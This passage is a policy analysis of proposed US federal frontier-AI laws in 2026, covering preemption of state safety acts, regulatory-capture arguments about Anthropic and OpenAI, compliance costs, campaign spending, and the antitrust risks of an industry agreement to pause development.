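Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. The revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits about recursive self-improvement. She had not released the full text by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

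The table shows what each proposal would do to New York's 72-hour deadline.

| Proposal | Effect on New York's deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | New York could not enforce it for ten years, or would lose federal money if it did | Rejected by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
| Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Survives unless it conflicts with the federal act | Discussion draft |
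| Great American AI Act, June | Suspended for three years, at least for unreleased models; federal deadline of 15 days | Split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Ends if the ban covers existing laws; federal deadline of 72 hours | In committee |
| Senate talks, September | Probably ends | No law |
| Trahan's revision, November | Survives if it is more protective than the federal rule | Summary only |

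If federal law sets a floor, somebody has to decide whether it or a state law is more protective. That is easy for deadlines but harder for audits. Illinois will require a yearly audit from any frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act would require a similar audit, but only from developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The Illinois law therefore covers a high-revenue developer that spends less than this, while the federal bill covers a start-up that has spent that much of its investors' money but has little revenue. A court could reasonably call either law more protective, so Congress would do better to compare individual duties than whole statutes.

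Democrats can't pass a bill alone, because they need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 Senate votes that end a filibuster, and Trump can veto the result. Overriding a veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. But Democrats who favour state regulation don't need to pass anything, because the state acts stay in force if Congress does nothing. The companies that want a single set of national rules need a new law, so their bargaining position is weaker than it was in June. They may also face more state laws soon, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November.

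### What the companies want

OpenAI asked for federal preemption of state rules in March 2025. Its later idea of "reverse federalism", which treats state laws as models for a federal one, is compatible with a federal law that lets states add stricter rules or one that bars them from doing so. But OpenAI has repeatedly complained about inconsistent state rules, which suggests it wants states to stop adding their own once Congress has acted.

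Anthropic opposed the ten-year moratorium, and its October 2026 draft bill would have preempted only some state safety laws. Amodei has since called for a federal law that sets a minimum and lets states go further.

Whether a federal law set a floor or a ceiling for state rules would matter most for ideas that no state has tried yet. If Congress copied Illinois and required audits everywhere, a floor would let New York add a stricter test the following year, such as checking whether a model is safe instead of whether the company followed its plan. Under a ceiling, only Congress could add that test.

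### How much does a patchwork cost?

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on the group's assumption that uniform rules would speed up AI adoption. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about the cost of complying with different state laws.

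CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Most of them probably have little to do with catastrophic risk, so the FRONTIER Act would leave them in place. The three frontier acts are so similar that a developer can meet all their ordinary reporting deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. Preempting these acts would save companies some duplicate filings and fees, but these costs are small for a business that spends billions on training.

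The argument for uniform rules is much stronger when state laws conflict. Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can collect to do so. No state's frontier AI act forbids something that another state's requires. That could change if a dozen states wrote their own audit rules, and smaller developers would find those rules hardest to follow.

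### What states can teach Congress

Supporters of state regulation call the states laboratories of democracy, and the federal bills provide some evidence for this. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft gave companies 15 days to report an incident, as California does. Their July bill gives them 72 hours, as New York and Illinois do. They also adopted a yearly compliance audit very similar to Illinois's.

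So far, however, Congress can learn only from the wording of most of these laws, because the New York and Illinois acts are not yet in force and Illinois's audits are more than a year away. If Congress froze state law now, it would end this test of state rules before anyone had seen whether audits find problems that companies miss.

Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI "don’t stop at state lines". This is true, since a model built in a state with weak rules could cause a disaster in a state with strict ones. That is an argument for a federal minimum standard, but it does not justify making New York accept less protection than it wants.

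### The gap before federal rules begin

The FRONTIER Act as introduced could end state duties before most of their federal replacements begin. Its ban on state rules has no delayed start. Suppose that the bill became law on March 1, 2027, and that courts applied the ban to existing acts:

- On March 1, California, New York and Illinois would lose the power to enforce their rules on safety plans, audits and incident reports. Federal reports on new models would begin, and the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders.
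- By August 28, the Commerce Department would have to set up a system for receiving incident reports and write its minimum requirements for safety plans.
- On March 1, 2028, large developers would have to publish their plans and hire auditors.
- Verification organisations would begin their work up to a year after the department licensed the first one with room for a client. If that happened in December 2027, a very large developer could wait until December 2028.

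For a year, then, no law would require developers to have a safety plan, which California has required since January 2026. For up to six months, a developer that lost control of a model might have nowhere to report it, unless the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, in which case the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

The gap could last longer if the department missed its deadlines. The bill creates a new office to write the rules and to license verification organisations, but the only funding it provides is a registration fee to cover registration costs. Even with enough money, recruiting experts would take time because the office would compete for them with the companies it regulates.

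Congress could avoid most of this by ending each state duty only when its federal replacement takes effect. California's deadline for incident reports would stay in force until the federal reporting system opened, and Illinois would keep its audits until federal ones began. Companies would have to follow state rules for another year or so, which they are already preparing to do.

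## Are the companies asking for rules that favour themselves?

Some of what Anthropic and OpenAI want would help them against competitors, but most of the duties they propose would fall on themselves. Some critics accuse them of regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shapes the rules to serve its own interests. Others think the companies are asking for weak rules to avoid strong ones.

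### The capture argument

The accusation runs roughly as follows:

1. Tests, audits and reports cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one.
2. A company with billions in revenue can afford them and a newcomer can't.
3. The large companies help to write the rules, and they have close ties to the experts who would check compliance.
4. So the rules protect the large companies from competition.

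Sacks has made this charge the longest. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Freedom Bunker recalled. After Amodei published his five principles on November 30, 2026, Sacks objected that they would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Vice President Vance had said that September that it felt odd for AI companies to beg for regulation, which he called "a bit of a Trojan horse" (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*). Senator Hawley, who wants tougher liability for the companies, told a hearing on September 30 that they should get no antitrust exemption and no part in writing the rules, MeriTalk reported.

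Another version of the argument concerns large rivals instead of newcomers. Anthropic has volunteered to admit outside evaluators and wants the government to make its competitors do the same. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls this a classic case of raising rivals' costs. A general slowdown could also help whichever company is ahead, and Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

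Amodei replied on social media that equating regulation with capture was "overly simplified", because many people outside Silicon Valley think regulation restrains companies. That is a fair point about regulation in general, but it doesn't answer the charge about these particular rules. The accusers have interests too. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders fund campaigns for lighter rules, has billions of dollars invested in AI start-ups. Aidan Gomez, who attacked Amodei's plan as the work of "Silicon Valley incumbents", co-founded a smaller competitor, Cohere. Since nearly everyone in the debate has money at stake, it is more useful to ask what the rules would do.

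### The charge that they ask for too little

On September 12, the day Amodei published his first essay on pacing, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said it "doesn't go nearly far enough". He demanded a ban on self-improving AI and mandatory civil and criminal liability for companies whose AI does illegal things. He also asked Amodei to give his estimate of the chance of disaster, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu, another California Democrat, asked whether Amodei would certify that Anthropic could turn its models off.

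The best evidence that the companies want rules that favour themselves is a draft bill that Anthropic privately showed to congressional offices. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before the House. Anthropic was circulating the draft while Amodei, its chief executive, was publicly calling for slower development. His November principles are much stronger, but they came after the draft had leaked and been criticised.

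However, a company that only wanted weak laws in 2026 could have kept quiet, because Congress had passed nothing and the president opposed new mandates. Proposing mild rules makes more sense as insurance against a future Congress that might pass harsh ones. Such a Congress may take office in January, so the companies' behaviour next year will be better evidence of their motives than their behaviour so far.

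### Selling shares in a dangerous business

Anthropic held its initial public offering on November 19, 2026. In October, an opinion article on Common Dreams had argued that Congress should delay such offerings until it enacted licensing, independent testing, liability rules and compensation funds. Anthropic's draft prospectus reportedly warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The article objected to selling shares in such a business before any public authority had the power to stop it.

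Its main argument is about incentives. Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over a decade and could not cancel about 80% of it, so it would owe roughly $41 billion a year even if it paused releasing new models. It could still use the computers to serve customers or study safety, but a long pause would make the bills harder to pay. Once pension funds owned the shares, millions of households would also have a financial reason to oppose a slowdown. The Securities and Exchange Commission can delay an offering but cannot block it because the business is dangerous, so only Congress could have imposed the condition.

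The share offering is ambiguous evidence of motive. A company preparing to sell shares has reason to advertise, and warnings about a model's power can also serve as advertising. But telling investors that the industry should grow more slowly is an odd way to attract them. Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay eleven days after the shares began trading, which is mildly reassuring, although a delay long enough to reduce revenue noticeably would be a much better test.

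### Would a small firm ever qualify?

Most small firms would not meet the proposed thresholds. Anthropic's June framework covers only developers with both a large training run and very high AI revenue or research spending. A start-up with 50 employees that adapts a downloaded model to read insurance claims would have no duties under it. Amodei's November principles are also meant for companies at or near the frontier, so Sacks's objection that they would not suit "small custom models" seems misplaced.

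The FRONTIER Act's lowest tier has no minimum revenue, so a start-up could enter it by training one model with more than 10^26 operations. That would take one chip about 28 million hours at a full speed of a thousand trillion operations a second. If chips run at 40% of that speed and rent for $2 an hour, the training would cost about $140 million. A firm that can pay this can afford to publish a report on its model and tell the government about serious incidents. Congress should still make clear that a firm adapting somebody else's model has not trained it, since the state acts count later fine-tuning towards a model's total.

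People outside the companies have also argued for covering only large developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules aimed at models go out of date quickly, partly because a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. They would regulate the large company instead, as American law often does in finance and insurance. Ball is generally wary of safety mandates, so the idea is not simply a way for incumbents to favour themselves.

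A framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would burden newcomers. AI companies worth less than $1 billion would need a charter from a new federal authority, and larger ones would need approval from Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework doesn't define "AI company". Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed anything like it.

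The exemption for small firms may not last. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that Anthropic eventually wants to base its thresholds on capabilities instead of computing power. That would subject some smaller companies to the rules. But exempting them would leave a safety gap, because a small model that anyone can download and modify can also be dangerous. Congress can't fully satisfy both those worried about barriers to entry and those worried about small models.

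### What would compliance cost?

There seems to be no published estimate of the cost of complying with the federal proposals, but one contract gives a rough idea. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, or $200 million a year. That would be 0.4% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion, but 40% for one that had just reached the framework's $500 million revenue threshold, and few companies could survive that.

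The real gap is probably much smaller, because a company with one frontier model needs fewer evaluators than one with many. But even a tenth of Anthropic's bill would be 4% of the smaller developer's revenue. The capture argument is therefore strongest for medium-sized challengers that have just crossed a threshold, not for the start-ups its supporters usually mention. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by reserving its most demanding reviews for the largest developers. Congress could go further and pay for evaluators through a levy proportional to revenue.

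### Open models

Developers of open models have a better reason to complain. Amodei's fifth principle would require certain safeguards for models above a capability threshold. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, so the rule would in practice forbid open release above the threshold unless the agency accepted another kind of protection. The American Conservative suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term competitive threat to Anthropic and OpenAI, so both companies would gain from such a ban.

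The safety reason for treating open models differently is also real, and a rule can be justified and still help the people who proposed it. The harder problem is that American law would not stop Chinese developers from publishing their models, so a strict rule might mainly cause American users to download Chinese ones. Congress could limit the damage by having open models tested with their safeguards removed and blocking only those that prove dangerous.

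### What they paid for

Campaign spending is a useful check on speeches because it shows which politicians the donors wanted in office. Lobbying disclosures are less useful because they list how much a company spent and on which issues, but not which side it took.

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, dominated AI spending in the 2026 midterms. One, Leading the Future, wanted a single national approach to AI regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The other, Public First, backed candidates who favoured stricter oversight. The fundraising figures below come from election filings described in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and the election results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates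 Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by September 2026 | $125 million | $80 million |
| Best-known donors | Greg Brockman of OpenAI; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
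| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its win rates are weak evidence. The Bores race is more informative. Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost his congressional primary in June 2026. That month, OpenAI published a blueprint that treated the RAISE Act as a model for federal law, while a group that OpenAI's president had helped to fund was spending millions to defeat Bores.

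Brockman and his wife gave the group $25 million, and OpenAI's global policy chief was reportedly involved in conceiving it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). OpenAI says it is independent of the group, and Brockman can spend his own money as he likes. He dropped plans to give another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. On November 30 he and Altman published a memo calling for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI's policy seems to have moved towards regulation, as its support for the FRONTIER Act also suggests, but for much of the year its president's money went towards opposing regulation.

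Anthropic's spending matched its public position more closely. Public First also helped elect Scott Wiener, an architect of California's AI legislation, to the House. A company that only wanted to weaken regulation would be very unlikely to fund that. Still, the state laws these candidates wrote are fairly easy for Anthropic to obey, and some of the network's other donors are anonymous. Meta's leaders have said less about regulation, so its spending on state-level races is harder to compare with its stated views.

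### Why an agreement to slow down could be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn some agreements automatically, including agreements between competitors to produce less. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a joint pause could be condemned automatically because the companies would be agreeing to withhold products.

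Agreements between competitors to slow AI development are legally suspect for good reason. Suppose two companies each train two models a year, at $6 billion per model, because each fears falling behind. If they agree to train only one a year, each saves $6 billion and loses no customers to the other. The agreement would be profitable even if their models were perfectly safe.

Public safety may not be a valid defence either. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A judge might be more lenient with AI companies because a catastrophe would hurt people who never bought the product, but few companies would want to test this in court. Companies that lose an antitrust case can owe three times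 the damage they caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. A company that pauses on its own has made no agreement. If several companies each hire the same auditor to tell them when to pause, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work. A formal pact carries the most legal risk. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as verification and penalties for cheating, would also help prove an illegal agreement.

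### What exemption do the companies want?

Amodei asked in September for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. By October 7 the request had apparently grown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had said in September that his company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google.

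Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted the agencies to issue guidance or review particular plans in advance. The Justice Department's antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern and said in September that none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

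The critics are right that companies can already warn each other about dangers. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that their statement may not cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. A bill from Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would have the same limit. It would protect companies that share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Its sponsors have reportedly had it added to the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*.

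Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to order the pause itself, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Amodei's proposed waiting period would work this way if Congress enacted it, and the companies would then have much less need for an exemption. If Congress wanted a temporary exemption in the meantime, it could limit abuse with several conditions:

- The exemption would cover only listed dangers, such as loss of control or help with biological weapons.
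- Companies could not discuss prices, customers or commercial plans.
- A government official would attend the meetings and keep a record.
- An outside evaluator, not a rival, would decide when a pause began and ended.
- Smaller developers could take part on equal terms.
- The exemption would expire after a year or two unless Congress renewed it.

### Telling self-interest from concern

We cannot know Amodei's or Altman's motives, but some behaviour would be hard to explain by self-interest alone. A sincere company would accept changes that remove its advantage, such as a levy based on revenue or the random assignment of evaluators. It would ask for the same things in private as in public, which Anthropic did not clearly do in its October draft. It would keep supporting a rule after falling behind, when a slowdown no longer protected its lead. It would also accept liability on top of regulation,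 as Amodei does, whereas OpenAI has twice supported protection from lawsuits.

A company can also be both sincere and self-interested. Il Foglio cites the economist Bruce Yandle's story of "Bootleggers and Baptists", about laws that closed American liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported them for moral reasons, and bootleggers because they could sell more illegal drink. The bootleggers' profits don't determine whether the laws were good, and Congress can likewise judge a duty to report incidents by the burden it imposes and the information it provides, whatever Anthropic hopes to gain. Motives matter much more for an antitrust exemption, because the public would rely on the companies to use it for safety.
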